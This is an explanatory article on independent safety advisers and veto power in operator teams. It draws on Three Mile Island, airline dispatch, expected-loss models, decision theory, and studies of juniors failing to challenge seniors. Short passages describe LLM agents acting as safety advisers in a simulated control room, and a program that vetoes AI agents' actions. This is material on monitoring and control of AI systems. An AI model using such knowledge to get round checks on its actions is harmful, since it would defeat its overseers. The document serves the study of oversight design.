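# Independent safety advisers and veto power in human and AI operator teams

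## What are advisory authority, soft veto and hard veto?

Some teams that run dangerous systems include an adviser, a person or an AI that checks the senior operator's decisions for safety but does not run the system. The senior operator is the person or AI agent in command of the operation, such as a shift supervisor, an airline captain or a lead surgeon. Nuclear control rooms, airlines and chemical emergency crews all have advisers, and researchers have begun to give the role to AI systems.

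Organisations give advisers one of three levels of power. An adviser with advisory authority may object, but the senior operator may go ahead without giving a reason. A soft veto stops the decision until someone with the authority to override it does so and records why. A hard veto stops the decision, and nobody in the team can override it.

### One decision under four rules

A pressurised-water reactor keeps its core covered with water at high pressure. If water escapes, pumps force more in, which engineers call high-pressure injection. Suppose a shift supervisor sees the water level rising in the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates pressure in the cooling loop. The supervisor concludes that the loop holds too much water and wants to reduce injection. The adviser notices that pressure is falling while the level rises, and believes that the core is losing water through a leak.

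On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened and then failed to close. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes how the operators responded. The indicator light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it as proof that the valve had shut. They cut water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they worried that the plant was "going solid", or filling up with water. Much of the core was then uncovered for long periods. The Commission found that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left injection alone, even with the valve stuck open.

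With no adviser, the supervisor decides, and the reactor operators yield and turn the flow down. Any of them may question the order, but nobody has the specific job of doing so. The log records the new flow rate but no doubts about it. Three Mile Island was close to this case. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, hosted by a local citizens' group, four men handled the early stages: William Zewe (the shift supervisor in charge of both of the site's reactors), a shift foreman and two control room operators. More people would not necessarily have helped. The Kemeny Commission found that managers and engineers also had difficulty analysing events, and that long delays followed even after supervisory staff took charge. The other three rules make a difference only if the adviser has noticed the leak.

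An adviser with advisory authority must speak up, so they tell the supervisor that falling pressure and a rising level point to a leak. The supervisor should listen but does not have to answer, and may order the cut while the adviser is still talking. The adviser then yields. The rule does not require the supervisor to give a reason, so whether the disagreement is logged depends on the habits of whoever keeps the log.

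Under a soft veto, the adviser's objection stops the plan by default. Injection stays at 1,000 gallons a minute, and the supervisor must either drop the plan or override the objection. An override means going ahead with a decision despite an objection that had stopped it. If the supervisor is the one entitled to override, he or she gives a reason, someone logs it beside the objection, and the adviser yields.

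Having to give a written reason might not have achieved much in 1979. The crew had learned to hold the pressurizer at a specified level, and the level was high. A supervisor who sincerely believed that this justified the decision could have written it down in ten seconds. The requirement helps if it makes the supervisor check the pressure gauge again, or if somebody else reads the entry while there is still time to act.

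Under a hard veto, injection continues until the adviser withdraws the objection, and the supervisor can only try to persuade the adviser to do so. The log should record the objection and the reasons for it so that others can later judge the adviser. In the actual accident, a hard veto held by someone who had read the instruments correctly would have kept the core covered. But if the adviser is wrong and there is no leak, nobody in the room may turn the pumps down while the objection stands, so the pressurizer fills and the crew loses the steam cushion it uses to control pressure.

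### Override rules

A soft veto is only as strong as its override rule, which settles who may override, on what grounds, how fast and with what record. US nuclear regulation contains a good model of such a rule, although it governs departures from a plant's licence and has nothing to do with an adviser's objection. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers all four parts:

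- Who: an operator with a senior reactor operator's licence.
- Grounds: an emergency in which public health and safety require the departure, and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent.
- Speed: at once, without the regulator's prior approval.
- Record: a report to the regulator as soon as practical, and within one hour at the latest.

Under the policy in *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a notice on these emergency rules, any licensed senior operator for the unit may decide whether to depart from a license requirement, but more senior company staff make the decision if they are available.

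Small changes to an override rule can make a soft veto much weaker or stronger. If supervisors may override objections to their own decisions, the veto adds a pause and a signature. If the only person who may override is a plant manager asleep at home, the veto is in practice hard until the manager answers the phone. Hospital prescribing software is near the weak end of the scale where the doctor who wrote the order can dismiss an alert by entering a reason.

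### The four-mode scale

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, give a compact statement of the whole scale. They built a simulated nuclear control room and staffed it with LLM agents, meaning large language models that can take actions through tools or send messages to other agents. One agent, the senior reactor operator, holds final command. Another, the safety technical advisor, reviews decisions independently and works in one of four modes:

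- A0, disabled: the simulation runs without an adviser.
- A1, advisory-only: the adviser reports but cannot veto.
- A2, soft-veto: the senior reactor operator may override a veto with a documented reason.
- A3, hard-veto: nobody may override a veto.

These definitions are narrower than the general ones in one respect. In A2, the agent with final command can also override the veto, so it can clear an objection to its own decision. A human organisation can give that power to someone else, which makes the soft veto considerably stronger. A hard veto is final only within the team. A company or regulator may still be able to reverse it, but usually too late to affect a decision that has to be made within minutes.

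### Veto, substitution and command

A veto blocks a decision without replacing it with another. At US airlines, for example, a dispatcher on the ground plans flights and follows their progress. Under eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* (1996), the federal rule for domestic and international scheduled flights, the captain and the dispatcher sign a flight's release only if both believe the flight is safe. Each can therefore keep the aircraft at the gate but cannot send it off alone.

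Substitution goes further, because the person who objects also chooses what happens instead. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the dispatcher responsible for cancelling or redispatching a flight that, in the dispatcher's or the captain's opinion, cannot operate or continue safely as planned. Cancelling only blocks the flight, while redispatching substitutes a different plan. The power to substitute makes sense once an aircraft is in the air, because refusing to let it continue, without offering an alternative, would leave the crew without a destination.

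The safety officer in a chemical emergency has powers of both veto and substitution. DOE's *Requirements For Chemical Emergency Management* (2003), a US Energy Department handbook, restates a federal workplace rule under which this officer may "alter, suspend, or terminate" activities that pose an imminent danger. Suspending and terminating are vetoes on work already under way, and altering is substitution. The officer must immediately tell the incident commander, who runs the response, what needs correcting. The trade magazine ISHN describes the officer's power as authority to override the commander's decisions. This common use of "override" is the opposite of the one adopted above, where the override belongs to the side that wants to go ahead.

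Command is broader than either power because it is the continuing authority to direct people and carries responsibility for the result. In the control room that the NRC manual describes, a unit supervisor has command of one reactor and directly supervises its operators, while a shift manager above the supervisor is responsible for the safe operation of the plant. The adviser is outside this chain of command. *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021) quotes the guidance that created the shift technical advisor after Three Mile Island, which gave the advisor no duties for "manipulation of controls or command of operations". Without those duties, the adviser can focus more on the state of the plant, but an adviser who sees what should be done has to get somebody else to do it.

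An adviser also differs from a colleague who checks that an action is carried out correctly. According to the NRC manual, most US nuclear plants require a second qualified operator to agree before the first one moves almost any control. This peer check catches mistakes such as reaching for the wrong switch or skipping a step in the procedure. It would not have caught the cut in injection, which the crew carried out as they intended.

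### Why a veto cannot make anyone act

A veto can only block a decision, and some of the worst errors are omissions that nobody decided on. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through the relief valve for over two hours. The crew could have ended the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line. They never decided to leave it open, because they did not know about the leak, so an adviser with a hard veto over their actions would have had nothing to veto. The Kemeny Commission compared this with a September 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open there too, and the crew interfered with injection in the same way, but they closed the block valve within about 20 minutes. The incident had no serious consequences, though the reactor was also running at only 9 percent power.

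The usefulness of a veto also depends on when the adviser arrives. An adviser who reaches the control room before the supervisor cuts injection can block the cut. Ten minutes after the cut, the pumps are already running at low flow, and the adviser cannot use a veto to make the supervisor restore it, because that requires a new action.

Organisations that want an objection to produce action have to grant a different power. They can give people standing permission to act. Under the NRC manual, for example, operators are to trip the reactor by hand, without asking anyone, whenever its safety is in jeopardy, and to start safety systems that failed to start automatically. Organisations can also attach a fixed response to the objection. At some airlines, if either pilot calls for a landing to be abandoned, the pilot flying must climb away. Third, they can turn inaction into a decision, for instance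 by requiring the adviser's consent to continue for more than ten minutes while pressure is falling and the cause is unknown. All three options require someone to have worked out in advance which action is safe.

### Formal power and influence

How often an adviser changes the outcome depends on more than the adviser's formal authority. Two rates describe the adviser's judgement. The detection rate is the share of unsafe decisions the adviser objects to, and the false-objection rate is the share of safe decisions the adviser objects to. If an adviser objects to 70 of 100 unsafe decisions, a hard veto stops all 70. With advisory authority, all 70 are stopped if the supervisor always listens, but only 35 if the supervisor heeds half of the objections. The 30 unsafe decisions the adviser didn't object to go ahead in every case.

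A veto may also go unused for years, and the reason is hard to tell. Supervisors may consult the adviser early and drop plans that would draw an objection, which would mean the veto is working well. Or the adviser may see the danger and not dare to speak. Psychologists and accident investigators call the difference in rank or perceived standing between two team members the authority gradient, and a steep one can silence even someone with full formal power to object. Counting vetoes cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to review the decisions that drew no objection.

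A job title can also hide how independent an adviser is, meaning how separate the adviser's information, reasoning, incentives and reporting line are from the senior operator's. In *Position Description Shift Advisor*, a document from one nuclear plant, the adviser supervises nobody and makes recommendations to the shift engineer, but also reports to that engineer and carries out whatever duties the engineer assigns. The chemical safety officer has far more formal power but a similar weakness, because the incident commander picks the officer, as ISHN notes.

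Giving a safety adviser separate information may matter more than giving them a separate boss. The Kemeny Commission accepted that Three Mile Island would have been "a relatively insignificant incident" if the operators had kept emergency cooling on, yet it refused to call operator error the fundamental cause. Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. An adviser who trusted the same misleading valve light as the crew would probably have agreed with them, in which case no level of authority would have helped.

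The table places some real roles on the scale by their formal power alone.

| Role | Place on the scale |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island control-room crew, first hours, 1979 | No adviser |
| Shift technical advisor, US nuclear plants | Advisory authority |
| Prescribing alert that a doctor can dismiss by entering a reason | Soft veto |
| Airline dispatcher before departure | Hard veto, which the captain holds too |
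| Pilot whose go-around call binds the pilot flying | Hard veto on landing, with a fixed action attached |
| Safety officer at a chemical emergency | Hard veto and substitution, in imminent danger only |

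## When does a veto prevent more harm than it causes?

A veto prevents some accidents but also stops some work that would have gone well. Whether it prevents more harm than it causes depends on how good the adviser is, how the senior operator responds to objections, and how much worse an accident is than a needless stop. A short formula for the expected loss, meaning the average harm per decision, combines these factors.

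### The expected-loss model

Suppose a senior operator makes many decisions, of which a share p is unsafe. Each unsafe decision that goes ahead causes an average loss of L. Without an adviser, they all go ahead, so the expected loss per decision is pL.

Now add an adviser who objects to a share h of the unsafe decisions (the detection rate) and a share f of the safe ones (the false-objection rate). An objection does not always change the outcome. Let u be the probability that the senior operator drops an unsafe decision after an objection, and s the probability that he or she drops a safe one. The team then avoids a share hu of its unsafe decisions and still carries out the remaining 1 − hu. It also loses a share fs of its safe decisions, at a cost of C each. The expected loss is therefore:

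p(1 − hu)L + (1 − p)fsC

In this simple version, the three levels of authority differ only in u and s. Both can be low under advisory authority and should be higher under a soft veto. A hard veto sets both to 1. It beats a soft veto when:

ph(1 − u)L > (1 − p)f(1 − s)C

A hard veto stops the team from overriding any of the adviser's objections, whether right or wrong. It therefore reduces total harm only if overriding correct objections would cause more harm than overriding mistaken ones would prevent.

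In this invented example, 2 percent of decisions are unsafe, and an unsafe decision causes a loss of 1,000 units. The adviser objects to 70 percent of unsafe decisions and 5 percent of safe ones. The last two columns show the expected loss when a needless stop causes a loss of 10 units and when it causes a loss of 500.

| Level of authority | u | s | Loss if C = 10 | Loss if C = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
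| No adviser | – | – | 20 | 20 |
| Advisory authority | 0.5 | 0.2 | 13.1 | 17.9 |
| Soft veto | 0.8 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 18.6 |
| Hard veto | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 30.5 |

Giving the adviser more power always helps when needless stops do little harm. But when a needless stop does half as much harm as an accident, the hard veto is worse than having no adviser, and advisory authority works best.

Out of 10,000 decisions, 200 are unsafe and 9,800 are safe. The adviser objects to 140 of the unsafe ones and 490 of the safe ones, so nearly four out of five objections are wrong, even though the adviser seldom objects to a safe decision. Advisory authority stops 70 unsafe decisions and causes 98 needless stops. A soft veto stops another 42 unsafe decisions and causes another 98 needless stops. A hard veto stops only 28 more and causes another 294 needless stops, or 10.5 for each additional unsafe decision it catches.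 The hard veto is the best choice if a needless stop does less than about 95 units of harm, the soft veto between 95 and 429, and advisory authority between 429 and 714. Above 714, the team would be better off without the adviser.

The soft veto does well in the middle because the invented operator has some judgement. This operator overrides 322 of the 630 objections, or 51 percent, and 294 of those overrides are correct because the work was safe. A high override rate therefore need not reflect contempt for the adviser. If the operator could not tell right objections from wrong ones, u and s would be equal. The expected loss would then change linearly with the share of objections heeded, and the best policy would be to heed all of them or none. The power to override therefore helps only if its holder can tell right objections from wrong ones. The senior operator may be badly placed to do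 that, having just proposed the decision, which is a reason to give the override to someone else.

The formula leaves out the time that every objection takes, even one that the operator overrides a minute later. C also varies a great deal from one decision to the next. Postponing a test may delay work by an afternoon, while wrongly stopping a crew from reducing water injection could itself damage a reactor.

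### When both people must agree

Economists have studied the same trade-off in companies and governments. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways for a pair of fallible people to decide whether to accept projects. In what they called a hierarchy, both people must approve a project. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, because a project that one person rejects goes to the other.

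If each person independently accepts a project with probability a, the hierarchy, which needs both approvals, accepts it with probability a². The polyarchy, which needs only one, accepts it with probability a(2 − a). Suppose each person accepts 80 percent of good projects and 25 percent of bad ones. The hierarchy then accepts 64 percent of the good projects and about 6 percent of the bad, while the polyarchy accepts 96 percent of the good and 44 percent of the bad. Requiring both approvals always blocks more projects of both kinds than requiring one.

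A hard veto turns the senior operator and the adviser into a hierarchy. Sah and Stiglitz noted that letting either person veto gives the same results as requiring both to approve, provided that coordination takes no time or effort. In an emergency it does, because whoever objects has to tell the others in time. If the adviser's message arrives late, the team goes ahead under a veto rule but waits under a rule that requires both to approve.

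The hierarchy and the polyarchy reach different decisions only when the two people disagree about a project. Sah and Stiglitz therefore compared them by asking whether projects that only one person approves are worth doing on average. If good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, the polyarchy does better when each person is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. Making bad projects more common or more harmful favours the hierarchy. Most operating decisions are safe, so a hard veto is justified only if L is large enough.

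Under a soft veto, someone reviews each disagreement and decides the outcome, so not every disagreement is treated the same way. Intermediate rules like this have some theoretical support. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same model, finds that a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is usually suboptimal. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which applies the theory to joint decisions by people and AI, cites earlier work in which intermediate forms achieved combinations of errors that neither pure form could, but required consulting more decision makers.

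The calculation with a² also assumes that the two people make their mistakes independently. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how far AI systems depart from this assumption. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, the openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. Repeated samples from the same model had a median of 1.00, so a second copy of a model added almost nothing as a check. Shared errors weaken a rule that requires everyone's approval. If two people each accept a quarter of bad proposals, together they approve about 6 percent when their errors are independent and 25 percent when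 they always err together.

An adviser's objection can prevent harm only when the senior operator has proposed something unsafe, which usually means that one competent person has already missed the hazard. An adviser with the same training and instruments may miss it too, even after spotting most hazards in a general test. Teams should therefore measure an adviser's detection rate using mistakes that real crews have made.

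Li and Hai also compared ways of choosing how many approvals a proposal needs. Simple majority voting had a loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by how serious each of the two types of error is, while still assuming the models erred independently, cut the loss to 52.50. Allowing for shared errors cut it further to 50.77. Most of the improvement came from weighing the seriousness of the errors, which a team can do before it knows much about how its errors overlap. However, the models were voting on benchmark questions with known answers, and no operator could overrule them.

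### How power changes behaviour

In the comparison so far, the only behavior that changes with the rules is how often the operator drops a decision. In practice, the rules would probably affect other behavior too. An operator who knows that someone else can stop a bad decision may check less carefully, which raises p, the share of unsafe decisions. In the invented example with C = 10, the hard veto loses its advantage over the soft veto if p rises from 2 percent to just over 2.8 percent.

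Sah and Stiglitz found this effect in their own model. When people can choose how strict to be, members of a hierarchy become more lenient because each knows that the other is also checking. The hierarchy then may not reject more bad projects than the polyarchy. In one worked case with equal gains and losses, the polyarchy earned more whenever good projects were in the minority. That same condition had favoured the hierarchy when strictness was fixed.

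Professional tennis is a real-world test of a reviewer whose decision is final. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, would publicly reverse the call if it was wrong. This is close to a hard veto that also corrects the decision, although it operates only when a player challenges a call. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' first calls in 109 matches without this review and 589 with it.

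Under review, officials' error rate for balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be chance, so they did not become visibly careless. But their mistakes shifted toward wrong "in" calls, which rose by 8.6 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm out, while wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 mm in. Officials seem to have avoided wrong "out" calls because these are more awkward to reverse. Play has already stopped, and the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it.

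The comparison is imperfect because tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When the researchers kept only events observed both with and without review, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically clear. Hawk-Eye is also right far more often than any safety adviser is likely to be. In an illustrative calculation by Almog and colleagues, the shift was still large enough to change a purchasing decision. They assumed that the system cost $50,000 per court per week and that a wrong "in" call cost ten times as much as a wrong "out" call. If officials behaved as before, the system would pay for itself once a wrong "out" call cost $386. With their actual behaviour under review, the figure was $435. A tournament that put the cost at $400 would therefore buy the system only if it ignored the change in behaviour. When both mistakes cost the same, however, the change made the system more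 valuable.

The adviser's behaviour may also change. An adviser whose objection will certainly halt the work may hesitate to raise doubtful cases, which lowers both h and f. Another may object more freely because objecting now has an effect. In the invented example with C = 10 and f unchanged, the hard veto does worse than the soft veto if the adviser's detection rate drops from 70 percent to below about 57 percent.

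The right level of caution for an adviser depends on what happens after an objection. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed this for automatic alarms in factories, cockpits and power plants. In their mathematical model, the alarm only advises a human monitor, who may examine the data and decide whether to act. Designers normally choose the alarm threshold that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and the person together. Their combined performance can improve considerably if the designer allows for the person's workload and way of monitoring.

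False alarms do extra damage when the person can ignore them, because they teach the person to ignore true alarms too. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and in the model it appears as a fall in u. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), summarise Sorkin and Woods's result as a warning that alarm and human together may outperform the human alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. People may also give a good alarm too little weight. Earlier research, which *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) set out to test, suggested that people adjust their judgement too little towards an aid's verdict.

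In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, however, student pilots performed better when false alarms were more common. They kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display whose alerts were right about three-quarters of the time. When the alerts produced four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied less readily than when the two errors were equally common, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the steering task. But more than half the aircraft were on a conflicting course, so 42 of the 58 alerts in the basic version with many false alarms were correct. In the invented example, only 22 percent of objections are correct, so an operator would probably lose patience much sooner.

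An adviser who gains a hard veto should reconsider when to object. The operator can no longer ignore a warning, so the cry-wolf effect matters less, but every false objection now stops the work. If needless stops do a lot of harm, the adviser should object less readily than before.

### Who gets the job

Veto power can also change who becomes the adviser, so comparing the same person with and without a veto can miss part of its effect. Managers who are happy to have a sharp critic with no formal power might choose someone more agreeable if the adviser can halt a project. An agreeable adviser with a veto may be less useful than a perceptive one who has to persuade people. In the invented example with C = 10, an adviser with a hard veto who detects 37 percent of unsafe decisions does about as well as one with only advisory authority who detects 70 percent.

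The opposite could also happen, because a post with real power may attract better candidates. This argument is about incentives and includes no estimate of the size of either effect. Still, it suggests that an organisation should decide who appoints the adviser at the same time as it decides the adviser's powers.

In a second paper, *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found that centralising the power to appoint managers makes the quality of managers vary more over time. Part of the reason is that a very capable person at the centre improves a great many appointments. The paper is about managers in general, but the same reasoning would apply to a company where one executive picks every safety adviser. The company might have excellent advisers in some years and poor ones in others, and the poor ones would do more damage under a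 hard veto.

### What a team has to measure

A list of past vetoes is not enough to estimate the numbers in the formula. *POLAR* (2026) describes a program that checks AI agents' actions before they take effect and can veto them, ask for consent or merely record a concern. In one set of simulated airline tasks, its veto raised the average task score from 0.351 to 0.462. The program blocked 1,745 decisions across six agents, but the paper acknowledges that nobody had independently labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so we cannot tell from the log how many vetoes were mistaken or how much harm they prevented.

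To estimate h and f, someone has to judge the safety of a sample of decisions, including some that drew no objection, without knowing what the adviser said. To estimate u and s, the team has to watch what the senior operator does after right and wrong objections. Under a hard veto, the team can't observe this because the operator never gets to choose. A team that starts with a hard veto can at least ask the operator to note, after each objection, whether they would have gone ahead.

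Small tests provide little information about rare failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in n operations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The exact one-sided limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so an adviser who catches all 30 unsafe decisions in a test could still have a miss rate as high as 9.5 percent. Showing that the miss rate is below 5 percent takes 59 unsafe decisions without a miss, and showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299. If only 2 percent of decisions are unsafe, a team would need about 15,000 ordinary decisions to encounter 299 unsafe ones, so most teams will have to stage them in a simulator. Thirty decisions by one crew also provide less information than one decision by each of 30 crews.

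Comparing levels of authority takes even more trials. Suppose researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting each difference in the invented example at the usual 5 percent significance level. To tell u = 0.5 from u = 0.8, they need about 39 correct objections at each level of authority, which takes about 56 unsafe decisions if the adviser detects 70 percent of them. To tell s = 0.2 from s = 0.4, they need about 82 false objections at each level, which takes about 1,640 safe decisions if the adviser objects to 5 percent of them. Researchers can save time by scripting the objections, but then they learn only how the operator responds, not how good the adviser is.

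Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the worst plausible values as a precaution can backfire when those values feed into a later decision. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when several such values are combined. Suppose an adviser makes no mistakes in 30 unsafe and 30 safe test decisions. Putting the upper limit of 9.5 percent into the formula for both error rates, with C = 500, gives a hard veto an expected loss of about 48, compared with 20 for no adviser, so the team would reject this adviser because it had run too few tests.

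A better approach is to vary each number over its plausible range and see whether the ranking changes. With C = 10, the hard veto in the invented example beats the soft veto unless the adviser objects to almost half of all safe decisions, so a rough estimate of the false-objection rate f is good enough. With C = 500, advisory authority beats the soft veto when f is 5 percent but not when f is below about 4.3 percent. Measuring f that precisely would take several thousand safe decisions and would rarely be worth the effort, because the two arrangements have almost equal expected losses in that range.

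## Why do people fail to stop a more senior operator?

The detection rate counts only the objections that an adviser makes, so an adviser who sees a danger and keeps quiet scores the same as one who never saw it. Accident investigators and medical researchers have documented much of this silence, mostly among junior people working under senior colleagues. Nearly all of their evidence concerns people with only advisory authority. A first officer, nurse or trainee doctor could object, but the captain or senior doctor could carry on regardless. Unlike an independent adviser, these people also helped to run the operation, and many needed a good report from the person they would have had to challenge. An adviser with a separate reporting line has less to lose, but may still be less experienced than the operator.

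### From noticing a danger to stopping it

To stop a senior operator's unsafe decision, someone has to notice the problem, judge it dangerous and speak up. The senior operator then has to understand the objection and act on it. If each of these five steps succeeds nine times out of ten, the team stops only 59 percent of its unsafe decisions.

In the 1970s, the British ergonomist Elwyn Edwards coined the term "trans-cockpit authority gradient" for the difference in authority between captains and their crews. According to *Authority Gradients*, an aviation safety reference article, a gradient is steep when one person holds most of the power and shallow when others take more part in decisions. People gain power through ability or force of character as well as rank, so two crews with the same ranks can have very different gradients.

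A large difference in rank could make junior people less likely to notice a senior's mistakes if they check a trusted senior less closely. Survey evidence suggests that rank has more effect on whether they speak up. Schwappach and Niederhauser (2019), in *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, surveyed 817 workers in Swiss hospitals. Staff with and without management duties had safety concerns about equally often, but those without them spoke up less and withheld concerns more. The differences were small, about 0.1 to 0.2 on a five-point scale, and the survey could not capture dangers that staff failed to notice.

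Rank also affects how people judge what they notice. *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* describes an experiment in which student aviators read identical biographies of two colleagues, one labelled "pilot" and the other "copilot", and rated the pilot higher. A junior who sees a senior do something odd may therefore conclude that the senior knows better. The senior sometimes does know better, which makes the habit of deferring hard to unlearn.

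Speaking up carries personal risks, such as looking foolish or losing a reference. Juniors often hint to reduce these risks, which makes the senior operator more likely to misunderstand. Even a clear objection may fail if the senior operator gives little weight to a junior's opinion. Failed objections discourage people from objecting again. In the Swiss survey, nurses agreed more strongly than doctors or psychologists that they sometimes lost heart because nothing changed after they raised a concern.

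### United Airlines Flight 173

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people on board was approaching Portland, Oregon. As the landing gear came down, the crew heard a loud thump and felt the aircraft swing to one side. The green light that should have confirmed the gear was locked stayed off. The captain delayed the landing, and the aircraft circled for about an hour while he investigated the fault and had the cabin prepared for an emergency landing.

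The gear was down and locked, but a damaged switch had kept the light off. The lowered gear and partly extended flaps made the aircraft burn fuel faster. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the fuel, but neither made clear how little time remained. The engines failed one after another, and the aircraft crashed about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

The captain had more than 27,600 flying hours, the first officer about 5,200 and the flight engineer about 3,900. US accident investigators concluded that the main cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond properly to his crew's remarks about it. They added that the other two either didn't fully grasp how critical the situation was or didn't manage to communicate their concern. The first officer and flight engineer may therefore have misjudged the danger or expressed it unclearly, or the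 captain may have misinterpreted what they said. Probably more than one of these happened.

As with the open valve at Three Mile Island, the crew would have had no decision to veto unless the captain had needed their consent to keep circling below a certain fuel level.

After the crash, investigators recommended training captains to involve their crews and training the other crew members to be more assertive. United began the first airline programme of this kind in 1981. The approach became known as crew resource management, which teaches crews to use all the people and information available to them.

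### Silence in other cockpits

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later looked for similar failures in 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, including Portland. NTSB's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) covers every airline accident from that period that had a major NTSB investigation and in which the board cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. Of the 302 errors the reviewers identified, 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them. In 53 of the 70 cases, the board had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

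Crews seem to have found decisions harder to challenge than procedural errors. The reviewers recorded a failure to challenge for 28 of the 51 errors in tactical decisions, such as continuing an unstable approach, but for only 11 of the 73 procedural errors, such as leaving out a checklist. These shares are rough because the records did not always show whether anyone had objected. The NTSB plausibly suggested that a reminder to turn on a transponder is hard to dispute, whereas a first officer who questions a decision may seem to be challenging the captain's authority.

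Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decision errors were omissions, often a captain's failure to abandon an approach. An omission gives the first officer no obvious moment to object. The first officer may have several minutes to speak and can spend all of them hoping that the captain is about to act.

The review cannot show how often silence leads to an accident, because it leaves out flights on which a first officer spoke up and the captain corrected the mistake. The reviewers also could not tell whether crew members missed an error or noticed it and said nothing. Inexperience may explain some of the failures, since more than half of the first officers were in their first year in that position.

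In a flight simulator experiment by Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971), captains secretly agreed to feign a subtle incapacitation during the final approach in poor weather. In about a quarter of the trials, the simulated aircraft hit the ground because the first officer did not take over. Taking the controls from a captain is harder than objecting, so this result is more relevant to taking over than to giving advice. It also shows the danger of relying only on the junior pilot's willingness to act.

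Surveys can distinguish people who missed a problem from those who noticed it and kept quiet. Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members of a European airline, including cabin crew, and found that they had stayed silent in about half of the situations when they thought they should speak. Their reasons included fear of damaging relationships or being punished. According to *PS in Aviation (Special Edition)*, a guide to research on psychological safety, this work and a 1999 study by Fischer and Orasanu show that differences in power affect speaking up more than gender or culture does. However, people answer these surveys from memory, and an event looks more clearly dangerous afterwards than it did at the time.

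Tarnow compared cockpit errors with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers obeyed instructions to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. He argued that better monitoring and challenging of captains might prevent up to 20 percent of aircraft accidents. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed 169 accidents involving major US airlines between 1983 and 1995 and found about 15, or roughly 9 percent, in which pilots had not correctly used the principles of crew resource management. That count includes teamwork failures other than failing to speak up, so Tarnow's figure is best treated as an upper limit.

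### When a senior doctor errs on purpose

*Facing hierarchy* (Garber, Posner and colleagues, 2022) tested how eight obstetrics residents, doctors in their third or fourth year of specialist training in Ottawa, responded to a senior colleague's staged mistake. Each was looking after a simulated patient in labour whose baby had an abnormal heart tracing that called for an urgent caesarean. A fifth-year resident played the supervising doctor and, unknown to the junior resident, followed a script to take no action.

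In interviews afterwards, the residents described three ways of responding. Some described the tracing accurately but left the supervisor to interpret it, and felt they had done their duty. Others arranged the facts to lead the supervisor to the right conclusion, without saying anything as explicit as "this baby might die". The most forceful residents openly pressed for surgery, and some of them talked of calling another senior doctor or moving the patient to the operating room themselves.

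The residents who only reported the facts had noticed the danger but hadn't objected. Several reasoned that the supervising doctor had final responsibility for the outcome. Advisory authority encourages this reasoning, because advisers can treat their job as finished once they have given their advice. Others persuaded themselves that a delay would probably make no difference.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common each response is, but they do show that an authority gradient can persist under a fairly obvious pretence. The juniors knew that the "supervisor" was a more senior resident and still deferred. Garber and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which anaesthesia residents struggled to challenge a mistaken supervisor whether the hierarchy was steep or flat, perhaps because one afternoon with a friendlier supervisor does not undo habits learned over years.

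In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024) studied whole obstetric teams by running one emergency scenario 13 times with 39 participants. In each run, a senior obstetrician secretly followed instructions to make five mistakes, such as requesting an unsuitable drug or responding too slowly to a call for help. The other participants were residents, nurses, midwives and family doctors.

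The obstetricians' colleagues rarely challenged them directly. Some went along with the mistakes, and others hinted by asking a question, stating a fact or starting to prepare equipment. The obstetricians had expected plain objections and were unsettled at first by the lack of them. Many realised only in the discussion afterwards that their colleagues had been trying to warn them. In those cases the junior had completed the first three steps, and the warning failed at the fourth.

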